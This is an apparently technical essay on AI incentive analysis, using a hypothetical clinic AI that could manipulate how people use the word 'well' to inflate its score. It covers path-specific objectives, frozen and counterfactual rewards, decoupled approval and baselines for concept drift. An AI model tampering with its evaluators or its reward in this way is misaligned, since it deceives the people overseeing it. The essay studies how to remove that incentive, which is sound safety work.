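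A record of past usage does cut the path. The designer could have assessors classify several hundred case histories before the AI starts, then score the AI by those classifications. The record has an arrow into the count, but the AI can't alter the record as long as the file is secure. Patients who resemble none of the recorded cases are harder to score. If somebody interprets the record on the day of assessment, that interpretation is a new variable which the AI can influence. The designer would need to set a rule for such patients in advance, for example that they are not counted as "well".

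### When usage informs a later decision

An AI that runs a clinic for years will observe usage again and act again. This adds the path $A_1 \to Z_2 \to A_2 \to H_3 \to U$ to the evidence diagram, where $A_2$ is the AI's second decision. The first decision can now affect the count through usage, so the diagram admits an ICI on $Z_2$.

This incentive differs from the one behind the campaign. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues observe that if every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use this criterion to distinguish incentives for direct control from incentives for information. In their example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake based on a fitness tracker's step count. Getting the user to exercise more would improve fitness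 directly, while updating the tracker's firmware would help only because a more accurate step count leads to a better recommendation.

We can extend the clinic example to show the value of the information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that being well really requires freedom from symptoms and a 50% chance that coping is enough. At its second decision, the AI can either treat the patients, leaving 60 symptom-free and 20 coping, or teach them to cope, leaving 40 symptom-free and 60 coping.

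| Second decision | Well patients if symptoms rule it out | Well patients if coping is enough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Teach coping | 40 | 100 | 70 |

Without further evidence, the AI can expect 70 patients whichever option it picks. If people's use of "well" always matches the real condition, the AI can pick the better option each time and expect 80. An earlier campaign that made everyone use "well" loosely would destroy this evidence and lower the expected number back to 70, so the AI has a reason to keep usage accurate.

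The AI therefore has an incentive to preserve the information in people's usage, which is weaker than a reason to leave usage alone. If usage matched the real condition only 90% of the time, the AI could expect 78, so it would gain up to 2 patients by training doctors to use the word more reliably. It would also lose nothing from a campaign that exactly reversed people's usage, as long as it knew about the reversal and interpreted their words accordingly. People may care about more than whether their usage stays informative.

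### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it at will:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}],$$

where $g^X$ is a new structural function for $X$ that the agent gets to choose. Decision analysts describe this value as the most one should pay a hypothetical wizard to control the variable. A clinic AI with such a wizard would treat the patients and make usage loose, for a count of 80. That is 13 more than it can expect from the campaign, so usage has value of control.

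Unlike an ICI, value of control doesn't require that the agent can influence the variable. In the example where a study makes usage loose on a roll of 1, the AI would benefit if the study always appeared, since it could then treat the patients and count on 80. But it can't affect whether the study appears, so it has no ICI on the study. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring it about. They developed the narrower concept of an ICI because value of control overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

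The graphical criterion for value of control is a directed path from the variable to a utility node that remains after deleting the arrows into the decision from observations an optimal agent can ignore. The agent can ignore an observation if, given the decision and the other observations, it adds no information about the utilities that the decision affects. For example, an AI that sees a survey of usage can ignore a newspaper summary based only on that survey, so the arrow from the summary to the decision is deleted.

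### Response incentives

A designer who defers to usage wants the AI to respond to it. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision in at least one case. The criterion is a directed path from the variable to the decision, again after deleting the arrows from observations that can be ignored.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school students attend and school affects grades, but gender doesn't affect grades. An accurate predictor ignores gender but uses the school, so it has a response incentive on race even though it doesn't observe race. That incentive is undesirable in this case, though a response incentive on a shutdown button is welcome.

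In the clinic example, a response incentive on usage is also desirable. Suppose the AI makes a single choice between treating patients and teaching them to cope, and observes usage that reliably reflects the real condition. Every optimal policy treats patients if usage is strict and teaches them to cope if it is loose. The AI cannot change the usage it has already observed, so it has a response incentive on usage but no ICI, which is the combination a designer wants.

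In a diagram with one decision, no variable can have both a response incentive and an instrumental control incentive (ICI). A response incentive needs a path from the variable to the decision, and an ICI needs a path from the decision to the variable. Together these paths would form a loop, which the diagram can't contain. The design aim is therefore for the AI to respond to the usage it observes before its decision and gain nothing by influencing usage afterwards.

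A response incentive extends to the causes of the usage the AI observes. If a drug company's advertising had changed how people talk before the AI consulted them, there would be a path from the advertising to the AI's decision, just as there is from a medical study.

### Intention

It seems natural to say that the campaigning AI intends to change usage. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a rough test of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to whether the outcome occurred.

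Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this idea. In their version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would make the alternative at least as good. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Leaving out one refinement, the condition for choosing policy $\pi$ over an alternative $\hat\pi$ is

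$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

where $Y$ is a smallest set of variables for which this holds. The clinic AI passes the test for usage. Treatment combined with the usage that the campaign would produce has an expected count of 78, which is more than the campaign's 67.

The refinement is about when an outcome is intended. On rolls from 2 to 9, usage is loose because of the campaign, so the AI intentionally causes the loose usage. On a roll of 1, the study would have made usage loose anyway, so the AI does not intentionally cause it. Ward and colleagues added this refinement because of a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, under which an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome only if it is the best one possible under the agent's policy. Suppose a video recommender gets its highest score when a user falls asleep with the app running,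 which the recommender cannot influence. By the earlier definition, it intends only this outcome and not the ordinary viewing that it does cause.

An AI can have an ICI on usage without intending to change it. Suppose the campaign makes usage loose with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. The campaign's expected count drops to 61, so the AI treats the patients instead, which gives 62. It still has an ICI on usage, because treatment combined with the usage the campaign produces would yield 74. But the AI doesn't treat the patients in order to influence usage. If usage under the campaign were guaranteed to be the same as under treatment, the campaign's count would fall to 43, and the AI would still choose treatment. The AI's behaviour is harmless here, but it would choose the campaign if the campaign's success rate were above about 0.73.

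Intention also depends on what the agent believes about the environment, whereas an ICI depends on how the environment really works. If the AI wrongly believed that its leaflets had no effect on usage, it could not intend to change usage by sending them, but the ICI would be unaffected.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls the kind of intention described so far additive, because it adds an effect to the rejected option. He also defines a subtractive kind, closer to an ICI, which is present if the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative without its effect. Without its effect on usage, the campaign would have a count of 43, below treatment's 62, so the clinic AI has this intention as well. Both kinds have the same graphical criterion as an ICI. An objective that leaves no path from the action through usage to the score, as a path-specific objective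 is meant to do, therefore rules out an ICI and both kinds of intention. It doesn't rule out what Carey calls an impact incentive, where every optimal policy shifts usage but possibly only as a side effect.

### Several decisions

When an agent makes more than one decision, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with two dials, which opens at 9 and 9. The agent has an ICI on the second dial if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because the lock then stays shut wherever the second is set. Similarly, suppose usage becomes loose only if the clinic AI campaigns in both March and September. Then the AI gains from the March campaign only if it will also campaign in September.

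Benthall and Lujan describe this kind of dependence with a definition from earlier work. One decision strategically relies on another if changing the rule followed at the second can make an optimal rule at the first suboptimal. Farquhar and colleagues assume that the agent will make later decisions using the policy it currently expects to follow, which leaves one decision to analyse. The result then depends on whether that assumption is correct. For example, an analyst who assumed that the AI would not campaign in September would find no incentive for it to campaign in March.

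Carey's alternative is to ask whether the incentive exists for all optimal policies, for at least one of them, or for any policy, optimal or not. To rule out all three versions, we can take each decision in turn, treat the others as chance variables, and apply the single-decision criterion. If no path runs from that decision through usage to the score, there is no ICI there, whatever the agent does at the other decisions. In the example with two campaigns, such a path exists in both months.

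### What the graph cannot settle

The criterion can rule out an ICI when the path is missing, but it can't establish one when the path is present, because the function behind an arrow may ignore its input, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note. For example, the same diagram fits three versions of the clinic that differ only in how likely the campaign is to make usage loose. If the campaign made usage loose exactly when the study appears, which has probability 0.1, it would have no effect and there would be no ICI. If the probability were 0.7, there would be an ICI, but the AI would treat the patients. If it were 0.9, the AI would campaign.

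The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Estimating that requires knowing the size of the effects, such as how many people a campaign persuades. Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows one.

Carey notes that if the doctors know the AI's policy and adjust their behaviour to it, their policies and the AI's may influence each other along paths that a single-agent diagram doesn't show. A missing path in such a diagram is then less reassuring.

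The result can also depend on what the analyst treats as the agent. Carey considers a system that learns to estimate the total reward from each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. In a diagram of the whole system, the action affects later reward through the future state of the environment, so there can be an ICI on that state. In a diagram of only the part that picks the action, the future state is a side effect and no ICI is possible, even though the physical system is the same. In the clinic example, the estimates would be 43, 62 and 67. The diagram of the part that picks the action has no path through usage, yet that part still picks the campaign, whose estimate is the highest only because the campaign changes usage.

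## How does a path-specific objective remove that incentive?

The publicity campaign scores highest because its expected count of 67 includes 24 that come entirely through usage. A path-specific objective leaves those 24 out of the score. The AI could still run the campaign and change how people talk, but it would score no higher than if it carried on as before.

### Usage as a delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues designed these objectives to protect "delicate" state, meaning any part of the world that is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate influence). They call the rest of the world robust. In the clinic example, usage is the candidate for delicate state. The patients' health is robust because a designer can count symptoms and knows that fewer are better.

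They list five reasons why a state might be subtle, any one of which is enough. Usage fits some of them better than others.

- **Not ordered.** There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states. This applies if usage decides who is well, because nothing then makes the strict standard better or worse than the loose one. It applies less clearly if usage is evidence of a real condition. Accurate usage is then better than inaccurate usage, even if nobody can tell which is which.
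- **Vague.** A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designer to describe it. This is probably the best fit, since it is also the main reason for deferring to usage.
- **Unenforceable.** Once the agent has changed the state, the penalty for changing it may no longer work, as when the state is the physical implementation of the reward function. Usage has this weakness if the penalty depends on a word too. Suppose the designer deducts points for "misleading" publicity and lets the public judge what is misleading. A good campaign could change how people use that word as well.
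- **Illegal.** The law may forbid the reward. Deliberately influencing the price of an asset may be market manipulation, for example, but a clinic can ordinarily encourage people to use "well" more loosely without breaking any law.
- **Structural.** The designer may want to keep roles separate, as a hospital does if it wants its doctors to set the standard and its AI to treat patients.

The campaign shows that usage can also be manipulated. Leaving usage out of the score would not solve the problem, because usage can still affect health through sick pay.

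Removing the incentive makes the AI safe only if usage is also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at usage is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Another of their examples is software that makes users type a command before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. Usage would be stable if ordinary conversations with an AI changed it little, but nobody can assume that they do.

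### Effects along chosen paths

Birth-control pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood, and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can also cause thrombosis. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, defines the effect along one path as roughly how much the outcome would change if only that path transmitted the change in the cause. Weinberger explains the two effects by looking at the structural functions that relate the variables, and considers it a mistake to look for groups of women in which the pill acts differently, as earlier philosophers had done.

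*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the formal definition. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work without this side effect. The calculation should give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Setting everyone's aspirin to zero would give the wrong answer, because people also take aspirin for other reasons.

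The same distinction applies to usage. If a ministry imposed strict usage, it would block the AI's influence, but it would also block the influence of the medical study, which makes usage loose on a roll of 1. To remove only the AI's influence, the designer should take the usage there would have been without that influence.

Holding a variable at its default value can block a path the designer wants to keep. Suppose people relax their standard when they see many patients coping, which adds an arrow from health to usage. The action then affects the count through health along two paths, $A \to H \to U$, which the designer wants, and $A \to H \to Z \to U$, which the designer doesn't. Holding health at its default value would block both. Pearl's solution treats each arrow separately. The function for the count takes the patients' health as the action leaves it, while the function for usage takes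 the health they would have had under the default.

In general, let $a$ be the action, $\bar a$ the default action and $\epsilon$ the values of the chance factors. Let $G'$ be the part of the graph that contains the arrows the designer wants to keep, and $\tilde G'$ the arrows left out. Each variable $i$ has a structural function $f_i$, whose inputs fall into two groups: $\mathbf{pa}_i(G')$, which reach it by arrows in $G'$, and the rest. The modified function is

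$$\bar f_i = f_i\big(\mathbf{pa}_i(G'),\ \overline{\mathbf{pa}}_i(\tilde G'),\ \epsilon\big),$$

where the bar over the second group means that those inputs take the values they would have had under $\bar a$. The path-specific effect of $a$ on an outcome $Y$, written $SE_{G'}(a, \bar a; Y, \epsilon)$, is the value of $Y$ under $a$ minus its value under $\bar a$, with the modified functions in place.

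Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but not in general. If the AI in the clinic example could treat the patients and run the campaign at the same time, the expected count would be 78, which is 35 more than for carrying on. The effect through health alone is 19 and the effect through usage alone is 24. Their sum is 43, which is 8 more than the total effect, because treatment leaves fewer coping patients for loose usage to add to the count. A designer therefore can't calculate a path-specific score by subtracting the effect through usage from the total effect. That would give the combined action a score of 11, when its effect through health is 19.

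### Scoring the clinic's actions

For the clinic, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a default action. Here it is carrying on, though the designer could choose another, and the choice affects which changes in usage the AI will respond to.
2. In the model that produces the score, cut the arrow from the action to usage, along with any arrow from the patients' health to usage. If the second arrow stayed, the AI could still influence usage by changing how many patients cope. The study's effect on usage stays, and so do the arrows out of usage.
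3. Work out what usage would have been under the default. It is loose on a roll of 1 and strict on any other roll.
4. Score each action by combining its own effect on health with this default usage.

| Action | Ordinary expected count | Path-specific score on a roll of 1 | Path-specific score on rolls 2 to 10 | Expected path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 43 | 70 | 40 | 43 |
| Treat | 62 | 80 | 60 | 62 |
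| Publicity campaign | 67 | 70 | 40 | 43 |

The AI now treats the patients. Treatment keeps its full count because it never affected usage, while the campaign is no longer any better than carrying on.

The arrow from the AI's action to usage is cut only in the scoring model, and the AI can still change usage in the real clinic. If it ran the campaign and the die showed 5, people there would start to use "well" loosely and the assessors would count 70 patients, but the AI would score 40. Carey describes such an agent as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable. The clinic AI can go on talking to doctors, whereas the coin-toss safeguard for question-answering systems cuts an arrow in the world, because nobody reads the answers that earn reward.

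The designer therefore can't score the AI by the assessors' final count, and has to estimate what the count would have been under default usage. How well anyone can do this from data is a separate problem. Farquhar and colleagues add that the estimate must not depend on anything the AI's action affects. For example, if the designer estimated default usage from a survey taken after the AI had sent out its leaflets, the AI could raise its score by influencing the survey.

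The assessors' expected count falls from 67 to 62 when the AI switches from the campaign to treatment. Farquhar and colleagues regard this kind of lower return as intended, because the designer always cared about more than the reward function.

Cutting single arrows also helps when doctors judge who is well and the AI could leave symptoms out of the records. The designer can keep the arrow from the patients' health to what the doctors know ($H \to K$) and cut the one from the AI's action ($A \to K$), so that the score is calculated as if records were kept to the default standard. The AI can then still raise its score by curing patients, but not by hiding symptoms. It also gets no credit for improving the records, for example by ordering a useful test.

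### The general result

Farquhar and colleagues prove their result for an agent that acts repeatedly. At each time step $t$, the world has a robust state $S_t$ and a delicate state $Z_t$, and the agent takes an action $A_t$. To score the present action, they assume that the agent will follow some policy $\pi$ at later steps. The path-specific objective is then

$$\mathcal U^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\ \mathcal U, \epsilon),$$

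where $\mathcal U$ is the sum of the utilities over all steps. In words, it is the effect on total utility of taking $a$ instead of $\bar a$, counting only what travels along the arrows in $G'$.

Their Proposition 1 concerns the case where $G'$ leaves out every arrow into later delicate states from the agent's actions and from the robust state. It states, first, that this graph admits no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the delicate states. It also gives a simpler formula for the objective. Apart from a constant, it equals

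$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\ \mathbf Z_{\bar a},\ a}(\epsilon),$$

which is the total utility if the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ later, while all the delicate states $\mathbf Z$ take the values they would have had under $\bar a$.

For the clinic, this is the nested count $U_{a,\,Z_{\text{carry on}}}$. The constant is the utility of the default action, which has an expected value of 43. The path-specific effects of carrying on, treating and campaigning are 0, 19 and 0 on average, and adding 43 to each gives scores of 43, 62 and 43. Adding the same number to every effect doesn't change which action is best.

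An ICI requires a path from the action through a delicate state to utility. $G'$ has no path from the action to any delicate state, so it has no ICI on those states. The formula follows from Pearl's definition. Without those arrows, the delicate states take their default values wherever they serve as inputs, and the rest of the model works as usual.

Farquhar and colleagues look for incentives in the graph with the cut arrows, even though it misdescribes the clinic. They argue that an ICI belongs to the model in which the agent is optimal, and an agent trained on the path-specific score is optimal in that graph's model. The argument is sound, but it limits the result to agents that actually maximise that score. If someone later retrained the clinic AI on the assessors' actual counts, this would restore the path through usage and the incentive.

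### Earlier versions of the idea

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised an idea it credits to Chris Olah. The idea is that an AI should choose an action $A$ to maximise the utility of an outcome $C$, ignoring the action's effect through some quantity $B$. For example, $C$ could be the AI's reward and $B$ the source code of the program that calculates it. The AI would then try to earn reward but have no incentive to rewrite the code.

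Taylor's rule uses the AI's own behaviour as the default. Let $d$ be the probabilities with which the AI chooses its actions and $d'$ an alternative set of probabilities. The alternative has the value

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb E[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\quad B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\quad A' \sim d',\quad C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

$B$ results from an action drawn from $d$, while the outcome results from that $B$ and a separate action drawn from $d'$. The AI's behaviour $d$ is optimal if no alternative has a higher value than $d$.

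In the clinic, campaigning fails this test because, given the usage that a campaign produces, treatment would score 78 and the campaign 67. Treatment passes because, given the usage that accompanies it, treatment scores 62 and the other two actions score 43.

Sometimes no single action is optimal under a path-specific objective. A comment on the post gives the example of an AI that outputs 0 or 1 and an opponent who sees the output and copies it. The AI gets a utility of 1 if the two outputs differ. Whichever output it chooses, the other looks better if it ignores its effect on the opponent, so the only optimal behaviour is to choose at random. The formula gives this a value of 0.5, but the AI always gets 0, so a score that ignores a real effect can be a poor forecast of the outcome.

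*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to the post, suggests making $B$ artificially independent of the action. This requires assuming how likely each action is. If the three clinic actions are equally likely, usage is loose with probability of about 0.37, whichever action the AI takes. Treatment then scores about 67 and the other two actions 51.

Farquhar and colleagues extend Taylor's idea to many time steps and to other defaults. They also argue that several other safety proposals amount to path-specific objectives, each with its own way of filling in the delicate state.

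A frozen preference model is the simplest of these. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a model of a user's preferences separately and rewarding a recommender for the clicks this model predicts. Changing the user's opinions then earns the recommender nothing. The model must predict what the original user would click on, unaffected by earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on how users respond to each post on its own. In the clinic, assessors would have to classify the case histories before they saw any of the AI's leaflets.

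Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe counterfactual reward functions, where the agent maximises the reward function that would have existed if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate both this approach and freezing the model. With a frozen model, the agent can't influence its goal because it has to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago. With a counterfactual one, it can't influence its goal because it has to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on.

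A third proposal, decoupled approval, changes which action people give feedback on. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. Under their method, the agent takes one action, but the user rates another, drawn independently from the same policy. An action that inflates ratings then raises the rating of whichever action was drawn, not its own in particular. They prove that if tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action, the average training update for one of their algorithms is the same as it would be without tampering.

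The clinic doesn't meet this condition, because loose usage adds 20 to the count after treatment and 30 without it. Decoupled approval would still favour treatment, which gives a higher count than the campaign under both strict usage (60 to 40) and loose usage (80 to 70). Decoupled approval could fail if a campaign got people to use "well" in a way that ranked untreated patients above treated ones.

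| Proposal | Delicate state | Value used in the score | Equivalent for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model (Everitt and colleagues) | User's opinions | Opinions before the agent acts | Usage on the day the AI starts work |
| Counterfactual reward function (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues) | Reward function | Reward function that a safe policy would have led to | Usage if the AI had carried on |
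| Decoupled approval (Uesato and colleagues) | Process that produces feedback | Feedback after a separate draw from the agent's own policy | Usage that the AI's current policy tends to produce |

The match is looser when the AI makes several decisions. Suppose the clinic AI always scores itself by present usage, and expects to switch to next year's usage next year. If usage changes, its later decisions will be aimed at a different standard from today's, so it has a reason to stop usage from changing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues find this incentive in agents that evaluate the future by their current reward function and take into account that the function may change. The objective in Proposition 1 avoids this incentive because, in the scoring model, the AI's later decisions also take the default usage as input instead of actual usage.

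An agent that must infer a counterfactual reward function from the actual one still has a reason to make the actual one more informative. Similarly, a clinic AI that learns from how people use a concept has a reason to keep that usage accurate.

### Indifference to usage and keeping it unchanged

An AI with a path-specific objective doesn't try to protect usage. If the clinic AI could both treat the patients and run the campaign, it would score 62, the same as for treatment alone. It therefore has no reason to add the campaign, or to leave it out unless the campaign has some downside.

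A designer who wants usage to stay the same could instead use an impact measure, which penalises the AI when a variable moves away from a baseline. Suppose the AI receives the ordinary count but loses 30 points if usage is loose on the day of assessment. Carrying on, treating and campaigning then have expected scores of 40, 59 and 40, so the AI treats the patients, as it does under the path-specific objective.

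The two objectives differ if the AI can also suppress the medical study that would make usage loose. Treating the patients and suppressing the study guarantees strict usage and a count of 60. Under the impact measure, this beats the 59 for treatment alone, so the AI suppresses the study. Under the path-specific objective, both options score 62, so the AI gains nothing by suppressing it. More generally, Carey points out that an impact measure creates an ICI on the variable it protects, because the AI gains by keeping that variable near its baseline.

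Sometimes a designer would want the AI to protect people from others' influence. Carey gives the example of a recommender whose users might be drawn into political extremism by other people's content. A recommender with a path-specific objective has no reason to defend them, whereas one with a suitable impact measure does. Similarly, if a drug company ran a campaign to make healthy people think of themselves as ill, a clinic AI that was indifferent to how people use the concept of illness would have no reason to oppose it.

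Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this indifference with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns the 10. An agent whose score assumes that the person is still on the path takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path, because that is now its starting state. It also has no reason to help the person out of the river.

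## Does the AI stay responsive to legitimate changes in the concept?

People sometimes change how they use a word for reasons they would endorse, and a designer who defers to usage wants the AI to follow these legitimate changes. A path-specific objective scores the AI using a baseline, which is the usage that would have occurred under a default, so the AI follows a change only if the baseline includes it.

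In a new version of the clinic example, people call patients with normal test results "well", even those in chronic pain. People may come to think that a patient in chronic pain is not well, and that a patient without pain can be well despite slightly abnormal results. Each year, the AI can spend its budget on treating illnesses or running a pain clinic.

| Action | Patients who count as well, present usage | Patients who count as well, revised usage |
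|---|---|---|
| Treat | 60 | 45 |
| Pain clinic | 50 | 65 |

### Four baselines

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline: a fixed state, an assumed rule for how the state changes, and a forecast under a default policy. For a fixed state, the designer can fix usage once or fix it again at each decision. In the table, $z_t$ is usage and $s_t$ is the rest of the world, both at the time of the decision, and $n$ is the number of steps ahead.

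| Baseline | Usage assumed in the score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Usage on the day the AI started, $Z_0$ | A record of that usage |
| Re-fixed | Usage at the time of each decision, $z_t$ | A new survey before each decision |
| Assumed rule | Usage that develops by a rule the designer writes, $\hat p(Z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | Knowledge of how usage tends to change |
| Forecast | Usage that would develop if the AI followed a default policy $\bar\pi$, $p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A model of the whole system |

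Farquhar and colleagues tried these ideas in a simulated content recommender, with users' preferences in place of usage. The fixed baseline was the users' initial preferences. The assumed rule was that each user comes to like their favourite type of article slightly more at every step. The forecast assumed that the recommender picks articles at random. They regard the forecast as the most principled option and the others as heuristics for when a designer can't simulate the system well enough. They say the baseline must not depend on the policy the AI is currently learning, because the standard proofs that training converges would not apply otherwise.

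Let $p$ be the chance that people revise their usage before this year's assessment, whatever the AI does. An AI that forecasts usage expects a count of $60 - 15p$ if it treats and $50 + 15p$ if it runs the pain clinic, so it chooses the pain clinic when $p$ exceeds one third. An AI with frozen or re-fixed usage compares 60 with 50, so it treats however likely the revision is.

The frozen and re-fixed baselines lead to different actions once the revision has happened. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 in the first year, usage doesn't change after that, and each year brings 100 new patients. The last column gives the expected number of patients over two years who are well according to people's actual usage at each assessment.

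| Baseline | First year | Second year | Expected well patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Treat | Treat | 105 |
| Re-fixed | Treat | Pain clinic if people revised their usage, otherwise treat | 115 |
| Forecast | Pain clinic | Pain clinic if people revised their usage, otherwise treat | 120 |

An AI with an assumed rule does as well as the forecasting AI if the rule puts the first-year chance of revision above one third. Otherwise it does as well as the AI with re-fixed usage.

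### Usage frozen for good

Freezing usage is simple and works well for a word whose use hardly changes. If usage does change, freezing leaves the AI with an outdated standard and may also slow the change.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* examines this second effect for values. In its simulations, each person's values $V$ move not only towards their assistant's model $M$ but also towards the values $E$ that their surroundings favour at the time. For one person, leaving out chance and the influence of neighbours, the equations are

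$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence, $w$ is how fast the person learns from their surroundings, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its model. If $E$ moves at a constant speed $v$, the person's values end up trailing behind it by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v.$$

With the paper's default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), the lag is $40v$, twice what it would be without an assistant. The lag would rise to $220v$ if the assistant updated ten times more slowly, and fall to $22v$ if it updated fully at every step ($\lambda = 1$).

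A frozen model corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. With this setting, the equations imply that if $E$ jumps once and stays at its new value, the person's values move only a third of the way towards it and stop there.

The paper also simulates sudden shocks and measures how long people take to regain 90% of their earlier utility. Recovery times rose sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1. After an extreme shock, people with a strongly influential assistant remained badly adapted. They kept using it because their values and the assistant's model of them were out of date in the same way.

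These results assume that assistants pull people towards their past values and that one set of values suits the surroundings best. The first assumption seems plausible for a clinic AI that explains every result to patients in terms of the old standard. The second is doubtful for "well", since a designer who could identify the best standard wouldn't need to defer to how people use the word.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which a person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it. In one example, a therapy chatbot is trained on the current preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in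 and warn that periodic retraining may not fix it, because a person whom the AI has kept in one state may ask to stay there. Re-fixing usage therefore works better if the AI hasn't already been keeping usage from changing.

### Usage re-fixed at each decision

Re-fixing lets the AI adapt to a change without giving it a reason to cause one. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with their ice cream example, where the long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10 but blocked by a person. Alongside the ordinary reward, they calculate an "oracle" score, which represents what the designer wants and deducts 11 if the agent pushes the person into the river. The agents are not trained on this score.

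| Agent | Ordinary reward | Path-specific score | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | n/a | −1 |
| Path-specific, no accidents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, random action with probability 0.1 | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent takes a random action at each step with probability 0.1, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then deliberately takes the short path.

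The difference between 1.43 and 0.9 comes from the deduction of 11, so the accident must happen in roughly one run in twenty. An agent that still took the long path after an accident would earn 1 instead of 10 in those runs, which would lower its oracle score.

The agent caused the accident, but this makes no difference to how it acts. Similarly, suppose the clinic AI sends leaflets that explain test results, and the leaflets happen to make people care less about pain. At its next decision, an AI with re-fixed usage takes the new usage as given, just as it would if a medical discovery had caused the change.

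In the ice cream example, this is the right response by the oracle score, because the person is already in the river and taking the long path wouldn't help them. It is less clearly right for usage, because the AI would keep choosing treatments by a standard it had produced by accident, and each year's side effects would add to those of the year before. The assumed rule and the forecast have the same weakness, since both start from usage at the time of the decision.

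A designer can exclude earlier side effects by forecasting usage from the day the AI started, as if it had followed the default policy all along. The counterfactual reward functions of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues work like this. They point out that the AI may then ignore an actual update that would not have happened under the default policy. Suppose the AI treats so many patients successfully that doctors notice how many people with normal results are still in pain, and they revise their standard. If fewer patients had reached normal results under the default policy, the doctors might never have noticed. The AI would then disregard a revision that they made for good reasons.

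Re-fixing can also make an AI undo its own work. In the grid world of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, an agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks until the user corrects it to favour diamonds. After the correction, the agent may remove rocks it had pushed into the goal area. An agent that plans for the correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will last doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction.

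Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the choice between these designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. For a designer who defers to usage, letting people change it usually matters more, and the path-specific objective gives the AI no reason to stop them.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

An AI with re-fixed usage needs to know people's standard before each decision, but people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session contained 60 choices, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five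 sessions over up to two weeks.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated choice about 6 to 20% of the time. They were less consistent when several features favoured each patient than when nearly all favoured the same one. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. For some people, the models became simpler over time, with fewer features affecting the choice. For others, the changes looked random. Models trained to predict people's answers had error rates 5 to 16% higher for the less consistent participants.

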